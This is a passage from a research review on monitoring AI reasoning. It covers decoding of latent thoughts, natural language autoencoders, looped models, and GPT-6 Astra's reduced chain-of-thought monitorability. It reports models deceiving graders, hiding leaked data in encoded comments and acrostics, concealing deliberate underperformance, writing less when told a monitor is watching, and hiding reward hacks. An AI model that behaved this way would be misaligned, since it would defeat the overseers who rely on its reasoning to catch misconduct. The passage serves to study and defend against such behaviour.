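| Thought 2 | 30 | Result of the first step |
| Thought 3 | None | – |
| Thought 4 | 5, 8 | Inputs to the second step |
| Thought 5 | 40 | Result of the second step |
| Thought 6 | 30 | Input to the last step |
| State after thought 6 | 70 | Answer |

The list is easy to follow here for someone who knows the solution, but harder for someone who doesn't. For the third thought, the lens gives an end marker, a full stop and "whereas". Wrong numbers such as 44 and 74 also rank third at some positions, and the lens rarely shows whether the model is adding or multiplying.

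A reader with so many tokens to choose from could find a pattern by chance, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appear among the ten most likely tokens at an earlier position. When this Coconut model answered correctly, the program found the standard solution 54% of the time. Accepting other valid solutions raised this to 65%, and letting the program take numbers straight from the question raised it to 93%.

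They also tested Coconut on Llama 3.2 1B and CODI on both base models. These three models mostly stored results but not the numbers that went into them. The program found a valid solution for 65% to 71% of their correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, but only 8% to 17% when it couldn't. Chance explains little of this, because the program found solutions to unrelated problems in only 2% to 8% of cases, even with five tries. When the models answered wrongly, the program found a correct solution 24% to 36% of the time.

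A monitor usually doesn't know the solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method takes the most likely whole number at each thought, lists calculations that could produce it, and tests them by editing the question. If the 30 in Carmen's problem comes from 10 × 3, changing 3 crosswords to 6 should change the 30 to 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, the method recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67% when each had to pass all three.

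The method did much worse elsewhere. The rate for Coconut fell by up to 49 points on Llama, and on GPT-2 it was up to 62 points lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. A monitor could treat a missing chain as a warning that the answer may be wrong, but the missing chain wouldn't show what the model had done instead.

### Whether the model uses what the lens finds

A number can be readable in a state without affecting the answer, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe their decoding evidence as correlational. They also tested whether the models needed their thoughts by inserting the closing marker early to cut them short. On two sets of logic puzzles, Coconut and CODI rarely needed any thoughts to reach their usual answer, which agrees with Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' results from deleting Coconut's thoughts. On maths, the GPT-2 versions settled on an answer after about half to two-thirds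 of their thoughts.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe then trained each model to answer immediately, write out its steps or use continuous thoughts, so all three modes had the same training. On maths, using continuous thoughts changed accuracy by between −2.4 and +5.9 percentage points compared with answering immediately. Written reasoning beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. Some of these models may therefore do little latent reasoning to translate.

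They took this design from Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who used it with CODI on Llama 3.2 1B and found that the thoughts added 4.9 points on GSM8K. Cywiński and colleagues also tested what the thoughts store by activation patching, or copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another.

In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The intermediate values are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 × 2 = 16, and the answer is their sum, 24. The logit lens showed the 8 at the third thought and the 16 at the fifth. Replacing either thought with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, but using an average from problems with different values lowered it. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other positions.

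Cywiński and colleagues also put a different value into the fifth thought to see whether the answer would change to match. For example, changing the 16 to 20 should change the answer to 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave the matching answer far more often than when they inserted a random vector. It still didn't do so very often, possibly because the question continued to imply the original answer.

In another test, they blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's internal states over many versions of the question. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent thoughts raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Thoughts from other problems with the same intermediate values worked just as well.

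This is good evidence that CODI stores and uses these two numbers. However, the problems came from 20 templates that all needed exactly two intermediate values. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied CODI on chains of polynomial calculations. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) summarises their results as showing that the model held intermediate values on some multi-step problems but relied on compression and shortcuts for longer chains.

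Patterns in decoded states can also mislead. Earlier researchers had seen CODI alternate between storing and calculating on GPT-2, but *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) reports that it did not strictly alternate on Llama 3.2 1B. The paper also found Coconut's apparent breadth-first search in a comparison model, arguably more clearly than in Coconut.

In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced one thought at a time with zeros. (They are not the group behind the security study.) In several Coconut and CODI models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. These figures may overstate how much the thoughts matter, because a vector of zeros is an unnatural input. It was also the only replacement that made the chess model in *The Weight of Silence* collapse.

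Li, Bai and colleagues then measured how changing one thought shifted the answer probabilities at each later thought. In written reasoning, a change mostly affected the next step, but in latent reasoning the effect often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early thought to the last. A translation that presents each thought as following from the one before could therefore misdescribe the calculation even if every number in it is right.

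They also found that two ways of reading the same states gave different results for when a model settles on an answer. On yes-or-no questions, they scored each thought by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so 0.5 means undecided and 0 means committed. The models appeared committed from the start when scored with a fixed answer template. When a separate prompt was used to read the state, both answers kept substantial probability until the last thought.

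### Training a translator

The logit lens gives only single tokens, but a trained decoder can produce whole reasoning steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that even a simple linear map can reconstruct written steps from continuous thoughts with high fidelity. But training on latent states doesn't always help. In *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, translators trained on CODI's thoughts did worse than translators trained on ordinary text positions, possibly because CODI's thoughts remain close in form to the states of a model generating text.

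A decoder trained on written solutions needs someone to supply the right text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this by testing whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser V receives a hidden state h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor R sees only the description and tries to reproduce h. Training reduces the error

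L = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

and the developers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average hidden state. A reconstructor that always guessed h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries of the text that produced each state, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use, and the score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

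They tested the method on ordinary Claude models, which write out their reasoning. The method could in principle also work on continuous thoughts, since these are hidden states too. Engels and colleagues suggest it as an option if the logit lens stops working on future models.

NLAs can reveal things that a model's text leaves out. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to avoid macros, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The written output gave no reason, but the NLA described the line as a trick to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that researchers now commonly use NLAs to audit models before deployment, and reports similar unwritten reasoning about graders in Claude Opus 4.8.

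Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA's translations showed such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a suspicion in writing. In a blackmail scenario, however, fewer transcripts showed suspicion in the NLA's translations than in the model's own text, apparently because the researchers translated only 50 tokens from each long response.

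They sampled tokens because translation takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per state, describing six continuous thoughts would take about 3,000 tokens, while a written solution to the same maths problem takes about 25. Translating everything would therefore cancel out the efficiency gain from latent reasoning.

### Fluent and wrong

The main objection to these methods is that the model doesn't depend on the translation. An NLA's description can be wrong without affecting what the model does, because the model never takes the description as input. A mistake in a written reasoning step, by contrast, may spoil the answer, because later steps can rely on that step.

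Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs often invent details about the text a model is reading. For a passage about Korean history, the NLA named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens. Anyone can check these claims about the input against the text, but there is no such text for checking claims about what the model intends.

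The reconstruction test only partly answers this question. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the test shows whether a description identifies a state, not whether it describes the state correctly. A library shelf mark, for instance, identifies a book without describing its contents. In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalisers degenerate into garbled text while the reconstruction score kept rising.

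In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in descriptions from a publicly released NLA and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. The 2% is a lower bound, because the test often misses information that is present. Many of the missing details also seem to be absent from the hidden state, in which case no translator could recover them from that state alone.

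In small artificial experiments where the true content was known, Dingeto found a worse failure, in which the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes that used false statements to help the reconstructor recover the state. The reconstruction depended on 53% to 89% of these coded claims, but on only 8% to 23% with an independently trained reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their NLAs, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly.

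Changes to training may reduce these errors. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the reconstructor to model the whole range of states that would fit a description instead of making a single best guess. This limited the growth of invented claims while keeping the descriptions useful.

Dingeto instead trains the model under study to keep chosen content readable by a linear probe. In a small language model, the probe then distinguished true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without this training. It still detected lies written to fool the reconstruction test, with an AUROC of 0.95. But the developer has to choose the content in advance, so this wouldn't help detect a plan that nobody had thought to look for.

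Interventions can provide stronger evidence for an individual claim. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to mention a mouse instead. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

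That edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment is harder to explain that way. The model was told to give an odd number, but also that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, and adding the resulting difference to the hidden state, made odd numbers much more common. This supports the claim that the hidden state represented the reward and that this representation affected the answer. It doesn't verify the rest of the description or show what it left out.

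### Forcing DiffusionGemma to use the translation

Engels and colleagues addressed the objection more directly by making DiffusionGemma work from the translated states. In the blended vectors that the model passes between revisions, they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens, or only of tokens above 3%, and set all the other probabilities equal to each other. Either way, the model did as well as before on coding, maths and science benchmarks, so its performance on them didn't depend on the detail they had removed.

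Engels and colleagues then used 800 prompts from real users to check whether the remaining tokens made sense. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens either appeared at or near the same position in the final text or were closely related to tokens that did, even at the first revision. The eight most likely tokens included many that fitted neither description, especially late in the process. Most of these may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

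They found that DiffusionGemma is about as monitorable as Gemma 4 on the evaluations that Guan and colleagues designed. This finding doesn't cover tampering with tests, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one public evaluation of that kind. DiffusionGemma's long responses also span many blocks with only text passing between them, which probably helps the monitor. But it wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4, which would tend to make it harder to monitor.

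The final text can still omit a step that mattered. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". The model sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor would need the intermediate drafts to see this. Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, although they suspect it sometimes reasons in ways that its text doesn't show.

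### Reading a looped model between loops

Another natural place to apply the output layer is after each loop of a looped model. Ouro and Huginn are both trained to produce usable output after different numbers of loops. In one informal check of the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro, the decoded token was the same after every loop for more than 95% of tokens. A monitor could concentrate on the tokens that changed, but many of the changes affected only the phrasing, and knowing that a token changed isn't enough to tell why.

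The evidence on Huginn is less encouraging. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe work by Lu and colleagues (2025), who found no clear sign of step-by-step reasoning in its loops and saw decoded tokens become less meaningful as depth increased. Even when every loop gives a sensible token, that token is only a guess at the next word, so a monitor may learn little from it about the calculation behind it.

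### One number or a whole plan

Most successful decoding recovers single numbers from short calculations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report results for longer ones. The table gives the share of correct GPT-2 answers for which their program found a complete valid solution, using numbers from the question where needed.

| Steps in the solution | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 85% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% |
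| 4 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 38% | 20% |

The last row covers only 13 Coconut answers and 20 CODI answers. Some of the failures come from the search rather than the model. In one case, Coconut apparently added three numbers at once where the known solution added them in two steps. The search also handles decimals and numbers that span several tokens poorly.

Small decoding errors compound when a monitor needs every step. If it decoded each step correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, it would recover all of a five-step calculation 59% of the time, but all of a 50-step plan only 0.5% of the time. A monitor may not need every step to notice something suspicious, but missing one could change the meaning of the rest.

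*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues the opposite, that latent states may be easier to interpret than ordinary ones because each compresses a whole thought into one place. Results for CODI and Coconut give this some support on simple maths, but both models learned from written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may not work on models with weaker ties to language, and Cywiński and colleagues expect that reinforcement learning without written solutions could produce much stranger states.

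Plans are also harder to test than numbers. If a thought stores 30 because the model multiplied 10 by 3, a researcher can calculate what it should store if the question changes. Researchers have no similar formula for an intention to deceive. NLAs also describe one state at a time and can't show how a model combines states into an algorithm.

NLAs can sometimes recover a motive, however. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor access to a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the reward models used to grade it, and to hide that it was doing so. With an NLA, the auditor could identify the motive without seeing the training data. But the result depended on the layer. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned the individual flaws that the model exploited, but never the idea of exploiting a reward model.

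## Do looped models show less of their reasoning?

A looped model still writes words, but it may solve more of a problem before writing each one, which would leave a monitor less to read. This worry was mostly theoretical until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was less monitorable than its predecessor. Days earlier, *The Information* had reported that Astra was looped.

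### What OpenAI and the press said about Astra

*The Information*, citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, identified the technique as recurrent depth. It reported that models built this way reveal less of their thinking, though this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried that developers would push the technique further. As the story broke, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible.

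Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also said that CoT monitoring was getting worse for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Tomek Korbak, who worked at OpenAI at the time and was first author on the 2025 position paper on monitorability, attributed the drop to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both architecture and direct training pressure on the CoT. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the same position paper, which had asked developers to report how monitorable their models are.

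Pachocki's figure limits how deep Astra can be, but it doesn't show whether the model loops. Sheffield and colleagues estimated that the depth of open models grows by a factor of about 1.22 a year. GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra, and over that time ordinary growth would give

1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0

Astra could therefore have twice as many layers as GPT-4 without looping, or it could have about as many layers as GPT-4 and run them all twice.

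### What the system card measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that read only the CoT did worse on Astra, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative. At medium reasoning effort, the monitor did worse on Astra in almost every test environment, and more of Astra's CoTs were very short or empty. Most of the gap closed at longer CoT lengths, but some remained in two environments, one testing whether a patient's opinion sways the model's answer to a health question and the other testing for destructive actions.

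A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra usually hid them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. A monitor that saw both the CoT and the actions generally did worse on Astra.

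In those tests, nobody pushed the model to evade its monitor. OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured abilities that could help a model evade monitoring.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about how to write its CoT, for CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys a similar instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
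| CoT monitor's recall when the model must fail questions on purpose and hide it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no CoT, in human time (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The first two rows measure controllability, which is how well a model can shape its CoT on request. One instruction was to alternate upper and lower case throughout. In OpenAI's example, Sol never did this, while Astra did it from the first word as it solved a physics problem. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time.

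Astra also sometimes withholds reasoning without being told to. OpenAI told it to attack a decoy system, and a CoT monitor caught every successful attack. When the prompt also mentioned that a monitor was reading the CoT, Astra wrote much less. Some successful attacks then contained no CoT, and the monitor's recall fell substantially. A monitor with access to the actions still caught all of them. Looping might make it easier for Astra to attack silently, but the architecture was the same in every condition, so looping can't explain why Astra wrote less when told about the monitor.

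Astra still needs text for harder problems. During a coding job, OpenAI gave it secret maths problems that normally take it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor checking its CoT and actions for irrelevant maths always detected it. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that sufficiently difficult reasoning has to pass through the text, although the level of difficulty at which this applies has changed.

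### Two explanations that overlap

Wang and colleagues, who are not the group behind the full-bandwidth transformer, give two possible explanations for Astra's decline. One is greater capability, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and writes less to recover from them. In earlier work on MonitorBench, Han Wang and other researchers found that more capable models tend to be less monitorable. The other is looping, which gives the model more computation per token and so less need to write.

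The effects of looping and of greater capability are hard to separate because looping is itself a way to make a model more capable. Pretraining might improve what each pass through the layers achieves, and looping adds passes. Either change would let the model do more before it emits a token. Isolating the effect of looping requires changing only the number of loops. Outsiders can do that with Ouro, the open-weight looped model, but not with Astra.

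### More loops in the same model

Wang and colleagues ran the two reasoning versions of Ouro with four, six and eight loops. The weights stayed the same, so differences in training data or stored knowledge can't explain the results.

Wang and colleagues used eight tasks in which the prompt contains a cue. In five of them (logic, science, engineering, health and safety), the cue is the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (law, knowledge and preference), it is a condition that the model should take into account. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model served as the monitor and judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the cue. The monitor was scored by adjusted recall, capped at 1. Each prompt had an ordinary version, one that told the model not to mention the cue, and one that told it to evade a monitor.

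When the model was told not to mention the cue, its CoT revealed less with more loops on three of the eight tasks. The table gives results for the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro under that instruction. The accuracy figures are for prompts that include the cue.

| Task | Monitorability, 4 → 8 loops | Accuracy, 4 → 8 loops | Average tokens, 4 → 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% → 41.8% | 54.0% → 49.0% | 10,276 → 10,592 |
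| Science | 40.8% → 23.6% | 52.4% → 59.3% | 7,082 → 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% → 43.6% | 64.2% → 56.7% | 7,693 → 8,033 |

The trend was similar when the prompt mentioned a monitor. On the other five tasks, CoT monitorability stayed roughly stable.

Ouro was trained with four loops, and running it with eight made it much less accurate on a hard maths contest. A damaged model might fail to mention a cue simply because its reasoning had become muddled. Accuracy rose on one of the three tasks and fell on the other two, which is some evidence against this explanation, but it is weak because the prompt contains the right answer. Better evidence is that the larger Ouro did slightly better on the science questions with eight loops than with four, even without the cue. Across all tasks, models and concealment prompts, changes in accuracy didn't significantly correlate with changes in monitorability.

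Across all 32 combinations of task, model and prompt, the length of the CoT didn't explain the changes in how much the models revealed about the cue. The 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote slightly more on all three tasks while revealing less about the cue. The larger model did shorten its reasoning on logic, by about 16%.

In one puzzle, the model had to match five students to the chapters of a philosophy book. With four loops, it treated the user's guess as a target and referred to it 22 times. With six, it used the guess to check its work and referred to it six times. With eight, it reached the same answer without mentioning the guess. Wang and colleagues found similar shifts in other examples, but a few selected transcripts can't show how common these shifts were.

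The model with eight loops may be solving more of the puzzle internally, and so can leave the guess out. It may also just be better at following an instruction to keep quiet. The drops appeared under instructions to conceal, which gives some support to the second explanation and would make this a finding about controllability. Either explanation would matter to an overseer if a model were hiding something. But the experiment provides little evidence that extra loops make a model less open without an instruction to hide anything, which is the setting where OpenAI measured much of Astra's decline.

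Astra became harder to monitor mainly because it wrote less, and most of the loss disappeared at longer CoT lengths. Ouro, by contrast, wrote about as much as before but revealed less. Monitorability from actions also fell significantly on Ouro's law, knowledge and preference tasks as the loops increased, whereas Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's.

Ouro may not be a good guide to models trained with extra loops from the start. Wang and colleagues changed the number of loops only after training, so the model kept the writing habits it had learned with four loops. Reinforcement learning could teach a model with more hidden computation to skip the steps it no longer needs to write. They cite a September experiment by Kuhn and colleagues, who studied the effect through later training and, in one setting, found deep recurrent models less robustly monitorable than ordinary CoT models.

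### Looped and ordinary models side by side

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size, number of layers or effective depth. Its two passes may be closer to Astra's situation than Ouro's eight, given the limit Pachocki described. The table shows monitorability when the prompt told the models not to mention the cue.

| Model | How it resembles Nanbeige | Average over eight tasks | Logic |
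|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | – | 78.8% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Parameters | 76.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Parameters | 66.2% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Layers | 69.5% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Layers | 69.4% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective depth | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective depth | 75.4% | 74.5% |

The looped model beat five of the six on average. It also had the highest score on logic, the task where extra loops reduced Ouro's monitorability the most. With the ordinary prompts, it averaged 81.4%, while the others ranged from 67.2% to 76.9%.

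These models differ in training data, later training and general ability, so the comparison can't show that looping is harmless. A looped model might have been even more monitorable without its second pass. The comparison does show that other differences between models can easily outweigh whatever effect looping has, so knowing only that a model is looped isn't enough to predict that its CoT will reveal less than a competitor's.

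### How much Astra can do without writing

Astra's larger change is in its no-CoT capability. AISI's figure of 30.9 minutes is about 8.6 times Sol's, but OpenAI relays AISI's warning that Astra may have seen some of the test problems in training, which would inflate the result. AISI's later *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the researchers put Astra at about 40 minutes and every model tested before it at 6 minutes or less.

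*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by an independent group, reports a similar figure on a wider set of tasks, drawn from 37 benchmarks in an earlier study called *Think Fast*. The researchers told Astra to answer immediately and confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. They then fitted a curve relating its chance of success on a task to the time a person would need, and used the curve to estimate the time at which that chance is 50%.

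The fit worked badly because the tests were too easy. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and without enough failures on long tasks the curve had almost nothing to bend it down. On the 31 short-answer benchmarks it gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers tried two corrections:

- They added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour.
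- They removed the benchmarks that Astra had nearly maxed out, which gave 9 minutes. This is probably too low, because it discards Astra's best results.

The researchers' rough guess was 15 to 40 minutes. The corresponding figure for GPT-5.5 is 3.0 minutes, with a range from under a minute to about an hour. These numbers all depend heavily on which tasks the suite contains. On the 16 benchmarks where the researchers could fit a usable horizon for Astra alone, the horizons ranged from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of only two or three minutes.

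Scores on individual benchmarks avoid the problem of fitting a curve. These are some of the results without a CoT:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder patterns) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
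| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The biggest gains came on tasks that require several dependent steps, and Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. This is roughly what one would expect from looping, because a second pass gives the early layers another chance to retrieve a fact, with the result of the first retrieval available. That would fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that looping helps models combine facts.

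However, a stronger ordinary model could produce much of the same pattern. Astra also improved by 25 points on graduate-level science, where knowledge matters a lot, but gained little on sudoku, which needs many dependent steps. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler also raised Astra's chance-corrected accuracy on competition maths by 12 points. In an ordinary transformer, such filler provides more parallel computation but no extra depth. If the same holds for Astra, depth wasn't the only thing limiting its accuracy.

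### Perplexity and silent reasoning

If looping isn't responsible for Astra's no-CoT capability, better pretraining is the main alternative. The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the actual next token surprises the model by s bits on average, then

perplexity = 2^s

A lower perplexity means better predictions. A model with an average surprise of 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

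Better prediction plausibly requires more silent reasoning, because ordinary text often gives a result without the steps behind it. A model that reads John's problem followed by the words "He needs" predicts the next token well only if it can work out the answer, 60, in one pass. Pretraining rewards the model for doing this, whether or not anyone wants it to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated training data affect no-CoT capability and controllability. Lower perplexity in the base model (the model after pretraining) and some changes in architecture improved no-CoT reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their CoTs as they become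 more intelligent.

That conclusion partly supports Pachocki's account, since monitorability can decline with no change in architecture, as he said. But the same study also identifies architecture as one cause of silent reasoning, so a general trend towards lower perplexity doesn't rule out looping as a cause in Astra's case.

In a 5 December post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT capability, and argues that architectural improvements such as looping can raise this capability further. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger, newer and deeper, and any of these could explain the correlation by helping them reason silently.

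Looping adds a difficulty of its own because it can lower perplexity. Ouro's gate relies on this when it decides whether to run another loop. The effect of looping on silent reasoning therefore has two parts:

total effect = effect through lower perplexity + effect at the same perplexity

If looped and ordinary models fell on the same line relating perplexity to no-CoT capability, the second part would be zero, but the first part might still be large. A developer could then truthfully say that perplexity accounts for the whole change, even if looping caused the drop in perplexity.

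No-CoT capability is also only a proxy for monitorability, as OpenAI acknowledges. It measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, but a monitor depends on the reasoning that appears in the CoT. Two models might both be able to solve John's problem without a CoT, yet one might still write out its working every time. The proxy can also fail in the other direction, because a model that needs its CoT may still leave things out of it, as Bürger and colleagues found.

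AISI's finding on controllability is similarly limited. 凤凰网 notes that it applies to models explicitly told to leave something out of their reasoning, and that AISI gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. Even recent models struggled to keep leaving it out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words.

### What training could have changed

Looping is a poor explanation for the rise in controllability. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability increased with model size but fell quickly with more training after pretraining. Korbak said in September that Astra's controllability had instead risen during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. The architecture presumably stayed the same during that training, so something the model learned must have caused the rise. Looping could still have made that easier to learn, and Korbak also said that controllability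 correlates strongly with no-CoT capability across several generations of models.

High controllability isn't new either. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its CoT better than any current model, and that nobody noticed at the model's release because the test didn't exist yet. Unless Gemini 3.1 Pro is looped too, a model can develop this ability without looping.

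Grading a model's reasoning during training can also make the model less open. Cheng quotes an experiment from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, a later Google model. In a small training run where the grader could see the model's thoughts, the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. (A reward hack earns a high score without doing the task properly.) In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

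OpenAI denies putting direct pressure of this kind on Astra's CoT, but indirect pressure is harder to rule out. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes the decline in monitorability partly to models becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning, and partly to better pretraining, which lets them do more without words. He adds that their reasoning is increasingly mixed with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of that communication, which blurs the line between text they train on and text they leave alone.

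Training for brevity could also explain why Astra shows less of its reasoning. Its shorter CoTs account for most of its lower monitorability, and Anwar and colleagues showed that training a model to reason briefly makes its CoT less informative. OpenAI hasn't attributed Astra's shorter reasoning to such training, but the drop in length alone doesn't show that extra computation per token made the words unnecessary.

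### How much of the decline to assign to looping

The jump in no-CoT capability is the change that looping most plausibly explains. Controllability has risen across recent models, but no model before Astra showed a similar jump in silent maths in AISI's tests. The jump also came much earlier than the trend suggested. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that no-CoT horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. AISI's figure for Astra is more than four times that, two years early. Either Astra's pretraining was unusually good for its date, or something else contributed, such as looping or contaminated test problems.

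Pachocki's limit on depth doesn't rule out a large contribution. In the experiments on open-weight models mentioned earlier, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the no-CoT horizon. If that relationship were causal, and if Astra were twice as deep as Sol, the horizon would grow by a factor of

2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2

AISI measured a factor of 8.6, so doubling the depth could in principle account for most of the jump. But both assumptions favour looping as the explanation. The open-weight experiments can't establish a causal link, especially for repeated layers, and OpenAI hasn't said how deep Sol is. If Sol was already nearly as deep as Astra, greater depth would explain very little of the jump.

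The evidence that looping reduces monitorability is weaker still. Better silent reasoning reduces monitorability only if the model then leaves something the monitor needs out of its CoT. Doubling Ouro's loops had that effect on three of eight tasks, under instructions to conceal, and its CoTs didn't generally get shorter, whereas Astra's did. The two-pass Nanbeige was about as monitorable as ordinary models, or more so. The evidence is therefore consistent with looping contributing substantially to what Astra can do silently and less to what its CoT fails to reveal. It doesn't justify putting a percentage on either contribution or treating looping as the main cause of the decline.

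## How can the gain and the cost be weighed against each other?

A developer choosing a design is better placed to weigh capability against monitorability than an outsider trying to explain Astra, because the developer can train both versions, score each on both measures, and plot one score against the other.

### Plotting capability against monitorability

Each point on such a plot is one model at one setting, such as a number of loops or a limit on reasoning length. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The points that no other point dominates form the trade-off curve. A developer would choose a point off the curve only because it is cheaper or faster to run.

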